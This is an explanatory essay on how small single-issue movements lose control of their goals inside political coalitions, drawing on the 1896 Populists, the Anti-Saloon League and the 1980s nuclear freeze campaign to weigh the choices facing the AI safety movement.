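# Entanglement risk: how a safety movement can lose control of its goals inside a political coalition

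## What entanglement means and how a movement loses control of its goals

Entanglement risk is the chance that a movement's ties to a coalition cause it to lose control of its goals, resources or reputation. The phrase is a working label rather than an established term in political science, though historians and sociologists have long described parts of the problem under other names. A coalition here means a lasting alliance of groups with different aims that support the same party, candidates or bills. The risk matters most to small movements focused on one danger, such as alcohol, nuclear weapons or a war. A recent example is the AI safety movement, meaning the researchers, advocacy groups, donors and activists who want to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI.

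Small movements seek allies because laws need majorities. How much they need allies depends partly on the electoral system. Where parties win seats in proportion to their votes, a movement can found its own party and win a few seats. Activists against nuclear power did this in several West European countries in the 1980s, after concluding that their alliance with the parties of the left would not change energy policy. *Social Movements in Interaction with Political Parties* (Hutter, Kriesi and Lorenzini, 2019) points out that a movement in a two-party system has little or no chance of winning an election by itself, so its members try to gain influence inside an existing party. Most American movements are in this position.

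A party, or any larger ally, can offer a movement votes in a legislature, money, and access to the people who draft laws. In return, some movements can offer voters or campaign volunteers. Others have expertise that a politician's staff lack, or the moral standing of people who seem to want nothing for themselves. A movement can also draw public attention to an issue that no party had taken up, which some politicians then take up from conviction and others because they see an advantage. Research on four West European countries, reviewed by Hutter and colleagues, found that parties were more likely to respond to protest when they were in opposition, and when their competitors had already reacted to the issue.

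The bargain tends to get worse for the movement after a victory. Before an election, a party wants help with turnout and a way to show that it cares about an issue. Once in office, its leaders answer to many interests and to voters in the middle, while the movement keeps making the same demands. But sometimes activists take over the party and pull it towards positions that drive moderate voters away. Hutter and colleagues argue that Western Europe's social democrats became middle-class parties because of their alliance with the movements of the 1970s and 1980s.

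### Capture, expendable use, steering and dilution

A movement can lose control of its goals in several ways, and people who complain about one often mean another. To tell these apart, suppose a group wants every lead water pipe in its state replaced and has joined one party to get this done.

A movement is captured when it can no longer refuse or leave its ally, so the ally decides how much the movement gets. For example, a group's members may dislike the other party, its donors may give to the allied party, and its director may hope for a post in the next administration. The allied party's leaders know this, so they can give the group a friendly hearing every year but never a bill, and it will still campaign for them. The political scientist Paul Frymer uses the term electoral capture for a voting group that one party ignores because the group has no other party to turn to. The remedy for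 capture is an exit threat, a movement's believable threat to withdraw its support or give it to a rival. The ally won't believe the threat if the group's members would never vote for the other side or stay at home.

Expendable use happens when a movement uses its people, money or reputation in fights whose gains go to its allies. Critics call this being cannon fodder. The pipe group's volunteers spend the autumn knocking on doors for a tax cut, and its best-known doctor signs a letter in support of a judge. The group's demand hasn't changed, but it has fewer volunteers to work on pipes, and half the state now regards its doctor as a partisan. Some of this happens in any alliance, since allies expect help in return for their own, but it becomes a loss when the help goes only one way.

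Steering is a gradual shift of the movement's own demands towards what its allies want. The party's donors own rental housing, so the group stops asking that landlords pay for the work. A year later it asks only for new pipes in schools. Steering is hard to see from inside because each step has a reason, and the people who take it may well believe in it. It is also hard to distinguish from learning, where a movement drops a demand because the demand was wrong. A rough test is whether the movement's members would still defend the new position if the ally disappeared.

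Dilution happens when an ally adopts a movement's demand in a weaker form that satisfies the public but doesn't achieve the movement's purpose. Here the group still asks for every lead pipe to be replaced, but the party passes a Safe Water Act that only requires landlords to test them. The newspapers report that the legislature has dealt with lead, the public stops asking, and the pipes stay in the ground. By contrast, an ordinary compromise, such as a law that replaced half the pipes, would leave fewer to replace later, and the group might be right to celebrate it.

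Capture is a condition that can last for years without any event a member would notice. The other three are events, and they happen more easily to a captured movement because it has no means of objecting. They can also happen to a movement that is free to leave. For example, a party can pass a weak law on a popular subject without any alliance.

### Two earlier ideas: co-optation and the conflationary alliance

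*TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the sociologist Philip Selznick, is the classic account of one way an organisation can lose control of its goals. It studies the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that the Roosevelt administration set up in the 1930s to dam a river and develop the poor region around it. Selznick defined co-optation as taking new elements into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence. In formal co-optation, the newcomers get a public seat and a share of the responsibility but little of the power. In informal co-optation, a strong outside interest gets a real say over decisions, often without a public seat. The authority informally co-opted the valley's established farm interests, which then shaped its agricultural programme.

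In Selznick's case, co-optation changed the organisation that absorbed outsiders, whereas people usually picture it quieting the radical who joins a committee. *New Organizational Leadership*, an article about international bodies that enlist private groups, draws on his point that co-optation can shift leadership from one organisation to another. In a retrospective talk fifty years later, summarised in *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and colleagues, 2015), Selznick warned against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organisation's positive goals. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the agency's history, puts more weight than Selznick did on New Deal conflicts and plain domination.

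A movement can lose control of its goals by taking a role in a party or by giving outsiders a role in its own leadership. It may accept an advisory seat from a party whose leaders want the movement's voters. In *Movements and Parties*, a study of American cases since the 1850s, Tarrow finds that party leaders respond to movements' demands to win new constituencies and at times also co-opt the movements. A movement may also bring a large donor or party strategist onto its board for protection, then find some years later that the newcomer sets its priorities.

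A second idea, besides co-optation, is the AI researcher Andrew Critch's concept of a conflationary alliance, which is held together by a word or demand that its members understand differently. Critch arrived at the term through conversations with about thirty people, mostly academics, between 2008 and 2018, which he describes in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). He asked each person whether they were conscious, then pressed them to describe what they had noticed in themselves when they said yes. Some described the mind examining its own workings, while others described being awake, feeling pleasure and pain, or sensing where their limbs were. More than four in five seemed surprised when he told them what others had answered. Almost all valued what they had described.

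So many people agree that "conscious beings deserve protection" even though they would protect different things. The more meanings a word has, the more people can rally around it, and Critch argues that such an alliance grows because of the confusion. The alliance lasts only while its members avoid defining the word, since a precise definition would split them into factions. They may do this deliberately or out of habit.

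The evidence for conflationary alliances is thin. Critch calls his method extremely informal and reports the answers from memory. One reader who reviewed the post thought the interviews could not support its conclusion, but found the concept valuable and probably right about consciousness. The concept is best taken as a description of something that can happen, without any claim about how often. In an ordinary political coalition, such as farmers and dockworkers who trade support for each other's bills, the members know they want different things. Members of a conflationary alliance may not find this out until someone has to draft the wording of a bill.

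### The People's Party in 1896

The Populists are the best-known American case of a movement that merged its campaign into a larger party's. Their party grew out of the Farmers' Alliances, organisations of indebted farmers that ran cooperative stores and, by their own count, had more than a million members around 1890. The farmers first tried to work through an existing party. In the South in 1890, the Alliance backed friendly Democrats and claimed 4 governors, 44 congressmen and 3 senators as its own, according to *Populism*, a collection of documents and historians' essays (Hackney, 1971). These men did little for the Alliance's programme once in office. In 1892 the Alliance joined with labour and reform groups to found the People's Party.

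The party's programme, the Omaha Platform, covered land, transport and money. It called for public ownership of the railroads and a graduated income tax. Its most original proposal was the subtreasury, under which a farmer could store his crop in a federal warehouse until prices improved and meanwhile borrow up to 80 per cent of its current value. The free coinage of silver was one of several demands. Under it, the government would mint coins from any silver people brought in, which would put more money into circulation, raise prices and make debts easier to repay. James B. Weaver ran for president on this platform in 1892 and won 1,027,329 votes, or 8.5 per cent of the total, and the party elected 10 representatives, 5 senators and 4 governors.

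Over the next four years silver became the party's leading demand. The leaders hoped that a moderate demand would bring in more voters, and silver had strong support in the mining states of the far West, where the party had already won half of its 22 electoral votes. In a passage quoted in the essay *Part III*, the historian John D. Hicks contrasted the old-time Populist, who might cherish the whole Omaha Platform, with the free-silver Populist, who "took seriously only the plank that he favored". A Colorado miner could support free silver because he dug the metal, and a Georgia cotton farmer could support it because he owed money. Free silver was close to being a conflationary demand, although plenty of Populists saw the difference and said so. It was also a case of steering, and the Populists did much of it to themselves before they had any national ally.

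In 1896 the Populist Party's managers delayed their convention until after the Democrats' convention. They expected gold-standard supporters to keep control of the Democratic Party, and they planned to recruit the silver Democrats who would then walk out. Instead, the Democrats adopted a free-silver platform and nominated William Jennings Bryan of Nebraska. According to Hackney, the Populists could then either run their own candidate, which would split the silver vote and ensure the defeat of any reformer, or join the Democrats, a tactic known as fusion, and risk their own members' loyalty. Those who wanted to stay independent called themselves "middle of the road", though they were the more radical wing. One of them, Tom Watson of Georgia, had warned that in his experience the party "never grows a single vote after that flesh pot feast begins". He was thinking partly of the South, where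 Democrats had spent six years defrauding Populists at the polls and sometimes killing them.

The delegates who met at St. Louis in July tried to keep their own program while joining a wider coalition. They reaffirmed the planks of 1892 and added public works for the unemployed, according to a history textbook from Macmillan. But in the last paragraph of their platform, which Teaching American History's *The Populist Party Platform* singles out, they suggested that the money question would decide the election and invited everyone who agreed on it to cooperate. They nominated Bryan but rejected his running mate Arthur Sewall, a bank president and railway director, and named Watson for vice-president instead. Sewall stayed on the Democratic ticket, so Bryan campaigned with two running mates, and lost to the Republican William McKinley.

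Silver dominated Bryan's campaign, though the Democrats also took a few other Populist planks, including the graduated income tax, as another Macmillan textbook notes. They left out the subtreasury and public ownership of the railroads, which was dilution. And since the People's Party now put its effort into electing a Democrat, its members' work that autumn also comes close to expendable use. Until the Democrats met, the Populists could bargain with the silver voters whom a gold Democrat would lose. Afterwards Bryan could expect most of those voters whatever the Populists did, so their exit threat gave them very little leverage.

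The party collapsed. Its presidential candidates in the next three elections came nowhere near Weaver's result, and it dissolved in 1909. Historians have argued ever since about how much of this to blame on fusion. Hackney reports general agreement that fusion did the party great harm. C. Vann Woodward, Watson's biographer, saw the retreat to silver as a desertion of the party's principles and held that its leaders had manipulated the convention to get Bryan endorsed. Robert Durden wrote more sympathetically of Marion Butler, the North Carolina senator who led the party's silver campaign, and Norman Pollack defended that campaign as the last assertion of Populist radicalism.

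Goodwyn (1978), in *A Critical Essay on Authorities*, rejects the terms of the argument, calling free silver a "shadow movement" and holding that Bryan was never a Populist. He locates the real movement in the farmers' cooperatives and the political education that came with them, and he treats their defeat as the central event. On his account the decisive loss came before St. Louis, since the cooperative stores had been failing for lack of capital and good management. Other facts suggest the party was in trouble by 1896. It had won only 4 House seats in 1894, down from 10. Farmers of the period had weak party loyalties, which Hackney gives as a reason third parties in America appear often and soon vanish. Macmillan's *The Decline of the Populists* points to quarrels over priorities and strategy that predated fusion and that fusion turned into a crisis.

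The party's total popular vote, however, peaked in 1894, two years before fusion. Winning more votes but fewer seats suggests that the party was stuck and had good reason to look for a partner. It seems likely, though impossible to test, that the Democrats' adoption of silver did more damage than the Populists' endorsement of Bryan, because a separate Populist ticket in 1896 would have had to compete for voters whose favourite demand now belonged to a party that could win. Fusion then removed the separate presidential ticket, the one thing that might have kept the organisation going in a reduced form.

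The fusionists had a case, too. In North Carolina the Populists allied with the Republicans, the weaker of the two big parties there, and Butler won his Senate seat. Two of the Populists' causes, the income tax and the direct election of senators, entered the Constitution in 1913. A farmer who cared more about the programme than the party might have thought this a fair exchange for the party's death. But it is hard to say how much the fusion of 1896 contributed to those amendments.

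### Why AI safety faces the choice

The AI safety movement has few voters of its own, but it has growing funds and a great deal of expertise, since many of its members build or study the systems they worry about. Some of its money now reaches elections through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Only legislatures can grant much of what the movement wants, including a favorable outcome in the fight over preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. A large part of the voting public is uneasy about AI for other reasons, such as jobs, children and electricity bills. Some in the movement see these voters as natural partners for shared policies. Others fear that talk of present harms will blur a message about superhuman systems that audiences already find hard to grasp. Critch listed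 "safety" among the words that may carry several meanings at once, though he did not argue the case. A parent who wants chatbots kept away from children and a researcher who wants to halt the training of larger models could both sign a petition for safe AI, then disagree about what the bill should contain.

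## The Anti-Saloon League, which supported candidates of both parties

A group of churchgoers in Oberlin, Ohio, founded the Anti-Saloon League in 1893 to close the country's saloons and eventually end the sale of alcohol. Unlike the Populists, who were still running their own candidates at the time, the League promised never to do so. It supported any Republican or Democrat who would vote for its bills. In January 1919 the states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drink across the United States.

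Opponents of alcohol, known as drys, already had a party, the Prohibition Party, which activists had founded in 1869. Its first presidential nominee won about 5,600 votes in 1872 and its most successful one won just over 270,000 in 1892, according to the encyclopedia article *Prohibition Party*. The party has never won an electoral vote, and its best share of the presidential vote was 2.2 per cent, according to Voteview, a database on Congress and its parties. It did better in towns and counties, but only one of its members ever won a seat in Congress.

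The Prohibition Party may have decided who became president in 1884. New York decided the election, and 0.1 per cent of the vote there separated the two main candidates, as Makeley points out in *The Impact of John St. John's Campaign in New York State*. The Democrat Grover Cleveland won, ending a run of Republican victories going back to Lincoln. But even if the people who voted for St. John, the Prohibition nominee, made the difference, Cleveland owed them nothing, because they had voted for someone else. A party whose supporters vote only for its own candidate has little to offer other politicians in exchange for backing its goals.

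### How the League worked

Howard Hyde Russell, a minister and the League's first superintendent, described its plan in *The Anti-Saloon Conflict* about three years after the founding. Under its constitution, the League was to "form no political party" and seek help from the members and officers of every party. Republicans, Democrats, Populists and members of the Prohibition Party sat on its state board. Nobody had to change party to join, so the League could recruit people who would never have voted for St. John.

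The League's main demand in Ohio was local option, a law that would let the voters of a county, town or city ward ban saloons there. This was much less than the League eventually wanted, but it appealed to people who would have balked at a national ban. Because local option was a bill, the League could force each legislator to vote yes or no, and it did so in the Ohio House in 1894 and 1896. The bill got 36 votes and then 50. It didn't become law, but the League learned who its opponents were.

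Westerville Public Library's *Anti-Saloon League Is Formed* describes the rule the League followed at elections. If both candidates were dry, the League stayed out of the race. If one was dry and the other wet, it worked to defeat the wet one. If both were wet, it looked for a dry candidate to enter one party's primary. A candidate's other opinions and his own drinking made no difference. Historians call this a balance-of-power strategy because a bloc that belongs to neither party offers its votes to whichever candidate accepts its demand.

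The votes and the money came mostly from Protestant churches. On Anti-Saloon Sunday, all the churches in a district gave one of the day's services to a League speaker, and supporters pledged monthly subscriptions at League meetings. Russell reports an income of $8,000 in the first year and about $24,000 in the second, which helped pay for 22 full-time workers. By then the League had more than 700 local branches. It kept lists of dry voters, tracked elected officials' records and sent voter guides before elections.

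Legislators who voted against prohibition could expect the League to campaign against them. In Ohio it targeted seventy such legislators and drove them all from office, according to *Going Dry* (2011), in the magazine Humanities. Opponents also faced attacks in the dry press, floods of telegrams, private investigators and rumours about their finances. The political scientist Peter Odegard named this "pressure politics". Its best-known practitioner was Wayne Wheeler, a lawyer who became the League's most powerful lobbyist. A biographer credited him with controlling six Congresses and dictating to two presidents. That is surely an exaggeration, but a congressman who believed it had reason to vote as Wheeler wished.

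### The defeat of Governor Herrick in 1905

The League's most famous victim was Myron Herrick, a banker and the Republican governor of Ohio. He thought the Brannock Bill, a later local-option measure, went too far, so he threatened to veto it and worked to have legislators rewrite it. The League decided to remove him. According to Westerville Public Library's *Growing Influence*, the League first looked for a Republican to challenge him for the nomination, since Ohio was a Republican state. When that failed, it backed the Democrat, John M. Pattison.

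Herrick had won in 1903 by 475,560 votes to 361,748. In 1905 he lost to Pattison by 430,617 to 473,264. His vote fell by about 45,000, while the Democratic vote rose by about 112,000. The Prohibition Party's candidate won 13,061 votes, and Herrick would still have lost if all of them had gone to him.

The best evidence that the League caused Herrick's defeat is that Republicans won all the other state offices, as the Westerville account notes. If voters had just tired of the party, its other candidates should have lost too. But ten days after the vote, The Commoner (1905), William Jennings Bryan's weekly paper, listed other causes. George B. Cox, the Republican boss of Cincinnati, had dominated the convention that renominated Herrick, and the same convention had refused to endorse the regulation of railway rates. Democrats also won a majority in the legislature and took the mayor's office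 in Cincinnati by 15,000 votes, which suggests that voters were angry about more than liquor. Those angry with Cox may have punished Herrick in particular. The National Governors Association's short biography of Herrick attributes his defeat to his failure to act on measures that might have alienated one faction or another.

However, the League could have decided the result without being its main cause. Pattison would have lost if 21,324 of his voters, only 2.3 per cent of everyone who voted, had chosen Herrick instead. The League plausibly moved that many people, though no one can prove it, and politicians in both parties had reason to think it had. In February 1908 the Ohio legislature passed the Rose Law, which let voters petition for a county election on banning alcohol. Its sponsor, Isaiah Rose, was himself a Republican, as Gaffney (2019) notes in *The Rose that took Ohio counties dry*.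 The legislators who passed it had been elected on the day Herrick lost, and were still in office because Ohio had extended their term to three years.

### When a small bloc can decide an election

A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, because one total falls and the other rises. Suppose 1,000 people vote and the winner leads by 520 to 480. If 21 of his supporters switch, he loses by 499 to 501. A bloc can therefore reverse a result by switching if it is larger than half the winner's margin. If its members will only stay home, it must be larger than the whole margin, which here means at least 41 people.

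The method works best in close contests. Herrick's margin in 1903 was 13 percentage points, and about 6.6 per cent of voters would have had to switch to defeat him. The method also requires voters who care more about the issue than about their party and will follow the League's advice to vote Republican one year and Democratic the next. Churches were good at producing voters like this. A movement without such voters gains much less from the method, and this limit matters for proposals that AI safety groups stay single-issue.

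Opponents can also use the same tactic. If a promise to vote dry loses a candidate as many wet votes as it wins him dry ones, he has no reason to make it. The League was fortunate that the liquor industry was slow to organise. Many brewers expected a ban on spirits to exempt beer, so they left the distillers to fight by themselves. Most people who drank seem to have chosen their legislators on other grounds.

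The League also had to know whether politicians kept their promises. It could check a promise to vote for a particular bill against the roll call, but a candidate who had promised only to take the liquor problem seriously could always claim that he had. Specific promises made dilution harder, though not impossible, since Herrick's objections to the Brannock Bill were partly an attempt to weaken it.

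A small bloc does not have this leverage in a referendum, because there are no candidates to pressure and its votes count only in proportion to their number. In Ohio, where the League was founded, prohibition supporters narrowly lost a statewide referendum in 1917 and did not win one until 1918, according to Ohio State University.

### From local option to the Constitution

By 1913 nearly half the area of the United States had gone dry, much of it through local option. Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* records that the League announced its campaign for a constitutional amendment that year at a convention in Columbus. Drys gained seats in the 1914 elections, but the amendment fell short of the required two-thirds majority when Congress voted on it soon afterwards, according to Westerville Public Library's *The March to National Prohibition*.

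The First World War changed this. The League argued that grain should go to food instead of drink, and it reminded the public that many brewers had German names. People who doubted Prohibition kept quiet for fear of seeming disloyal. Congress banned the use of grain for distilling in August 1917 and passed a temporary prohibition act in November 1918, so the country was already going dry when Nebraska became the thirty-sixth state to ratify the amendment. According to Humanities, Prohibition would probably never have come without the war. If this is right, the League's method built a dry bloc in Congress large enough to take advantage of an emergency, but might not have won the amendment in peacetime.

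The League also had allies outside the churches, including labour unions, industrialists, settlement-house workers in poor city districts and Black leaders. Each had some reason to support Prohibition, but they did not all want the same thing. The amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, and the Volstead Act, the law that enforced it, defined them broadly enough to include ordinary beer. The law's severity surprised many of the amendment's supporters. In this respect the final campaign was a conflationary alliance, and it broke up when Congress had to write the definition.

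### The dispute over the Ku Klux Klan

Because the League ignored a candidate's other opinions, it had no grounds for rejecting a Klansman who voted dry. The Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s preached against immigrants, Catholics and Black Americans. The Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Prohibition in the United States* estimates that the Klan had between two and five million members at its height. The Klan also supported Prohibition, and its members sometimes raided bootleggers themselves.

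Historians disagree about how close the League and the Klan were. The blog AmericanStudier (2023) describes them as allies throughout the decade, in both politics and enforcement. It cites the historian Howard Ball's work on Birmingham, Alabama, where a local journalist found it "hard to tell where the Anti-Saloon League ends and the Klan begins". League officials denied any involvement with Klan vigilantes, and historians of prohibition have tended to agree with them.

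Pegram (2008), in *Hoodwinked*, takes a position between the two. He finds that poor enforcement of the dry laws pushed some League officials into informal ties with local Klans, and that the League tolerated some leaders who sympathised with the Klan, but he finds no extensive or lasting cooperation. His account deserves more weight than the journalist's remark about a single state, because he drew on the papers of two national League leaders and followed cases in Texas, Indiana, Alabama and Kansas. Still, letters to headquarters may leave out arrangements that county organisers made locally.

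The League was also short of money. Pegram cites an internal report from February 1925 showing that the League's receipts had fallen by more than $10,000 a month between 1923 and 1924. The shortfall probably made it harder to refuse volunteers who offered to enforce the law for free.

Even loose ties harmed the League's reputation. In the 1890s Russell had been proud that all three of Ohio's Catholic prelates endorsed its methods, and Catholic priests spoke at its meetings beside Protestant ministers. By the 1920s William Anderson, who ran the League in New York, and the Methodist bishop James Cannon were publicly disparaging Catholics. Many immigrants in the cities, where most of the country's population now lived, concluded that Prohibition was aimed at them.

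### Republican dependence and repeal

The League was also losing its choice between the parties. In 1928 the Democrats nominated Al Smith, a Catholic who opposed Prohibition, for president. According to *Anti-Saloon League*, an article in the online encyclopedia Citizendium, the League was less effective against him because its audience was already Republican. It had few new votes to bring to the Republican candidate, and it could not threaten to give its votes to Smith. So it had largely lost its exit threat, at least in presidential elections, although it had never joined a party. A balance-of-power strategy requires both parties to be willing to compete for a group's votes, and the League could not make the Democrats nominate a supporter of Prohibition.

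It is harder to show that the Republicans took advantage of this. Smith lost, and Prohibition lasted another five years. The greater danger was that the dry cause now depended on Republican victories. Prominent Democrats led the movement for repeal, Franklin Roosevelt won the presidency in 1932, and the Twenty-first Amendment ended Prohibition in December 1933.

Wheeler died in September 1927. Three months later the League's convention voted to give up his private pressure on officials in favour of publicity and education, as The Harvard Crimson (1927) reported. Time's *To Make a Better Country* remarked that the League had not been the same since his death. In *From Temperance to Wheelerism*, Bates traced the trouble further back, calling the history of prohibition the decline of a moral reform into "a mere struggle for power". This hostile verdict overlooks the years of Sunday meetings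 and the referendum that Ohio's drys won in 1918. But the convention's vote suggests that the League's leaders thought they had neglected public opinion.

The League might have lost in any case. Bootlegging and organised crime had discredited the law, and the government wanted the tax revenue that legal alcohol would bring. No lobby could have done much about either. But many legislators had voted for Prohibition because they feared the League's voters, and once those voters stopped deciding elections, these legislators had little reason to defend the amendment.

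## The nuclear freeze campaign and congressional Democrats, 1980–1984

The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign was an American mass movement to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from adding to their nuclear arsenals. It began with a four-page proposal in 1980. Two years later it brought hundreds of thousands of people to a rally in New York, and in 1984 the Democratic Party put the freeze in its platform. The two governments never negotiated a freeze. The campaign is probably the closest historical parallel to the AI safety movement, since both set out to restrain a technology that could kill enormous numbers of people and that few voters understood in detail.

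In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher in Massachusetts, spoke to antinuclear groups that wanted the United States to unilaterally stop building nuclear weapons. According to the historian Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop as well. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, asked both countries to adopt a mutual, verifiable freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and of the missiles and new aircraft designed to carry them.

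Calling for a "mutual" freeze addressed the old objection that disarmament would leave the United States weaker than the Soviet Union. It also meant that the United States could keep building weapons until the Soviets agreed to stop, which made a great difference once the freeze reached Congress.

Forsberg planned to win over peace groups first, then larger organisations and the general public, and to enter electoral politics only at the end. Activists in western Massachusetts didn't wait, and put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it carried 30 of the 33 communities there that chose Ronald Reagan for president on the same day.

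Much of the campaign's support came in reaction to Reagan's first year in office, when his administration began a large nuclear build-up and some of its members talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. On June 12, 1982, freeze supporters filled Central Park. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* puts the crowd at 750,000, while Wittner says nearly a million. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze and only Arizona rejected it, although California approved it by just 52 to 48 per cent. The state and local ballots together covered about a third of the national electorate. In five polls from 1983, support for the freeze averaged 72 per cent.

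The referendums were not binding, though. Only the president could negotiate with the Soviet Union, and Reagan opposed a freeze. Congress could urge him to change his mind, and it could also refuse to pay for new weapons, which did not require the Soviets' agreement.

### How the House changed the demand

Many members of Congress had their own reasons for supporting the freeze. The sociologist David Meyer argues in *How Social Movements Matter* that arms control groups and congressional supporters flocked to it in 1982 because they had few other visible alternatives to Reagan's policy. The freeze gave them a popular way to criticise him, whether or not they shared its aims.

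In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution. The House narrowly defeated its own version that year, which also called for approval of SALT II, an arms treaty the Senate had never ratified, according to Voteview. Democrats gained House seats in November, and peace groups claimed some of the credit. The freeze's supporters tried again in 1983.

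The new debate took 42 hours over six days, by Mackay's count in *The nuclear freeze resolution*. In March, supporters defeated attempts to make the freeze only an option and to exempt Reagan's nuclear build-up from it, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*.

Supporters of the freeze then began to lose ground. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that, just before the final vote, Reagan's supporters added a clause that would end any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. In a statement that the Reagan Library dates to May 5, 1983, Reagan still called an immediate freeze "fundamentally flawed", but he was pleased with the amendments and called this one "especially welcome".

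The House passed the resolution on May 4 by 278 votes to 149. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) summarises the final text. The MX missile is a good test of what that text meant. It was a new long-range missile with ten warheads that could each hit a different target. Forsberg's Call would have barred the United States from testing, building or deploying it once both countries had agreed to a freeze.

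Under the House resolution, negotiators would pursue an immediate freeze but would also "decide when and how" to achieve it. Until both countries ratified an agreement, the resolution would let the United States modernise its weapons and deploy new ones. After ratification, the United States could still replace its weapons one for one with others of the same type. The resolution also left submarines out of the freeze and protected NATO's 1979 plan to put new American missiles in Western Europe.

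Some of these clauses only spelled out what Forsberg had already conceded. A mutual freeze could not bind the United States before the Soviets accepted it, so allowing the country to keep building in the meantime changed the tone of the demand more than its content. The "when and how" wording did more damage, because it removed the urgency that had brought people to Central Park. The resolution was also non-binding. The Senate rejected a freeze that autumn, and Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed one.

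This was dilution, much like the Safe Water Act that only requires landlords to test their pipes. A congressman could vote for the resolution and truthfully say he had promised nothing about the MX missile. But NZPA-Reuter described the vote as a victory for the movement and a defeat for Reagan, and a casual reader could have concluded that Congress was now on the movement's side.

### The votes on the MX missile

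On May 24, less than three weeks later, the House approved money for the MX by 239 votes to 186. The two majorities add up to 517 votes in a House of 435 seats, so at least 82 members must have voted for both the freeze and the missile.

Many of them were probably Southern Democrats. Of the 72 House Democrats who supported the MX in a vote the following year, 51 were Southerners, according to Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984). Military spending seems to have been one reason. The same magazine's *The Freeze Down South* found that members from Arkansas and West Virginia, which received little Pentagon money, had better records on the freeze and on new weapons than members from the Deep South.

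Voting for the freeze pleased a large majority of the public and carried almost no political risk for members of Congress, because it cancelled no contracts and closed no factories. Voting for the MX missile protected them from the charge of being weak on the Soviet Union and let them join a bipartisan plan. The Scowcroft Commission, a panel Reagan had appointed, had recommended the missile, and Reagan presented its plan as a step towards arms reduction. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library, he thanked members of both parties after the MX vote and said it signalled that Americans were uniting in a search to protect their security, "reduce the level of nuclear weapons, and strengthen the peace".

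Some members may have believed that the Soviets would accept limits only if they faced a new American missile. Members who believed this and wanted a mutual freeze had a reason to fund the MX, so voting for both the freeze and the missile doesn't prove bad faith. But it does suggest that activists could infer very little from a member's vote on the freeze resolution about how that member would vote on an actual weapon.

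The House voted repeatedly on the MX missile. In March 1985 it released money for a second set of 21 missiles after a speech by Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Support of MX May Hurt Armed Services Panel Chief* (1985) reported that Republicans gave him a standing ovation and Democrats, who had recently made him chairman, hissed.

| Date | Proposal before the House | For | Against | Outcome | Source |
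|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | Delete all $988 million for the MX | 245 | 176 | MX loses its money | Voteview |
| May 1983 | Approve MX money | 239 | 186 | MX regains its money | Voteview |
| July 1983 | Strike MX procurement | 207 | 220 | MX survives | Voteview |
| November 1983 | Strike $2.2 billion for the MX | 208 | 217 | MX survives | Voteview |
| May 1984 | Stop MX funding | 212 | 218 | MX survives | Southern Changes |
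| March 1985 | Release $1.5 billion for 21 more missiles | 219 | 213 | MX production continues | Los Angeles Times |

The first two rows show that the freeze campaign's success at the polls and in the House did not stop the House from funding the MX missile. The House that refused to pay for the MX in December 1982 had been elected with Reagan in 1980. The new House had more Democrats and a majority for the freeze, but it funded the missile within five months. The Scowcroft plan may explain much of the change, since it gave doubtful members a reason to switch.

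Activists came within a few votes of defeating the MX missile, whose margin in Congress fell from 53 votes to 6 within a year. In *How to Save the World*, a 2024 review of antinuclear campaigns, Meyer argues that activism was part of the reason the military got fewer MX missiles than it had planned, and got them more slowly. Like the Anti-Saloon League, the activists who fought the missile could check a member's promise against a vote that had consequences.

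### The White House response

The administration tried to take over the movement's language. In memos that Maar found at the Reagan Library, officials discussed how to defeat or co-opt the freeze campaign. One aide, James Cicconi, argued in 1982 that the administration would not win over any significant part of the movement without adopting the word "freeze". Another official advised against mocking the activists, because their beliefs might have deep moral roots.

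Officials also looked for ways to split the coalition. The Catholic bishops were drafting a letter against the arms race, and an unsigned memo of December 1982 proposed that Reagan respond by campaigning harder against abortion. The bishops also opposed abortion, and some Catholic writers were already complaining that the bishops gave it less attention than nuclear weapons. Opponents can try to divide a broad coalition this way because most of its members also care about other issues.

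In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He could now say that he wanted to make nuclear weapons useless, which sounded more ambitious than a freeze. Maar gives two main reasons why the freeze did not decide the 1984 election: this programme, and the politicians who won votes by supporting the freeze and then weakened it.

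### Meyer's argument and the 1984 campaign

Meyer's explanation for the freeze movement's decline begins with how American government treats dissent. *Institutionalizing Dissent* (Meyer 1993) traces the design of the country's political institutions to James Madison and uses the freeze to study how they cope with protest. A movement grows when people lose faith in the officials and experts who usually handle an issue. Politicians respond with hearings, resolutions and promises, and activists move into lobbying and election work to use their new access. The government then appears to be dealing with the problem, so marching seems less urgent to everyone else. The coalition begins to split because its members disagree about whether they have won. *How to Save the World* calls this a paradox, since a government that responds to activists makes it harder for them to keep mobilising people.

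The events of 1984 fit this account fairly well. Six of the seven candidates for the Democratic nomination endorsed the freeze, and the campaign set up an electoral arm called Freeze Voter '84. Many activists supported Jesse Jackson in the primaries, while the more pragmatic ones backed Walter Mondale, who won the nomination but failed to make arms control a defining issue. Few committed freeze supporters were likely to vote for Reagan, so they had little to threaten Democrats with except staying home. Reagan won in a landslide, and the freeze disappeared from public debate. The later anti-war movement, by contrast, lost many of its activists because an ally had taken office.

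The decline had other causes. In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, which made Americans less willing to trust it to keep any agreement. News coverage of the freeze fell quickly after 1983, according to Wittner. The movement might have shrunk by 1985 even if it had stayed out of the election.

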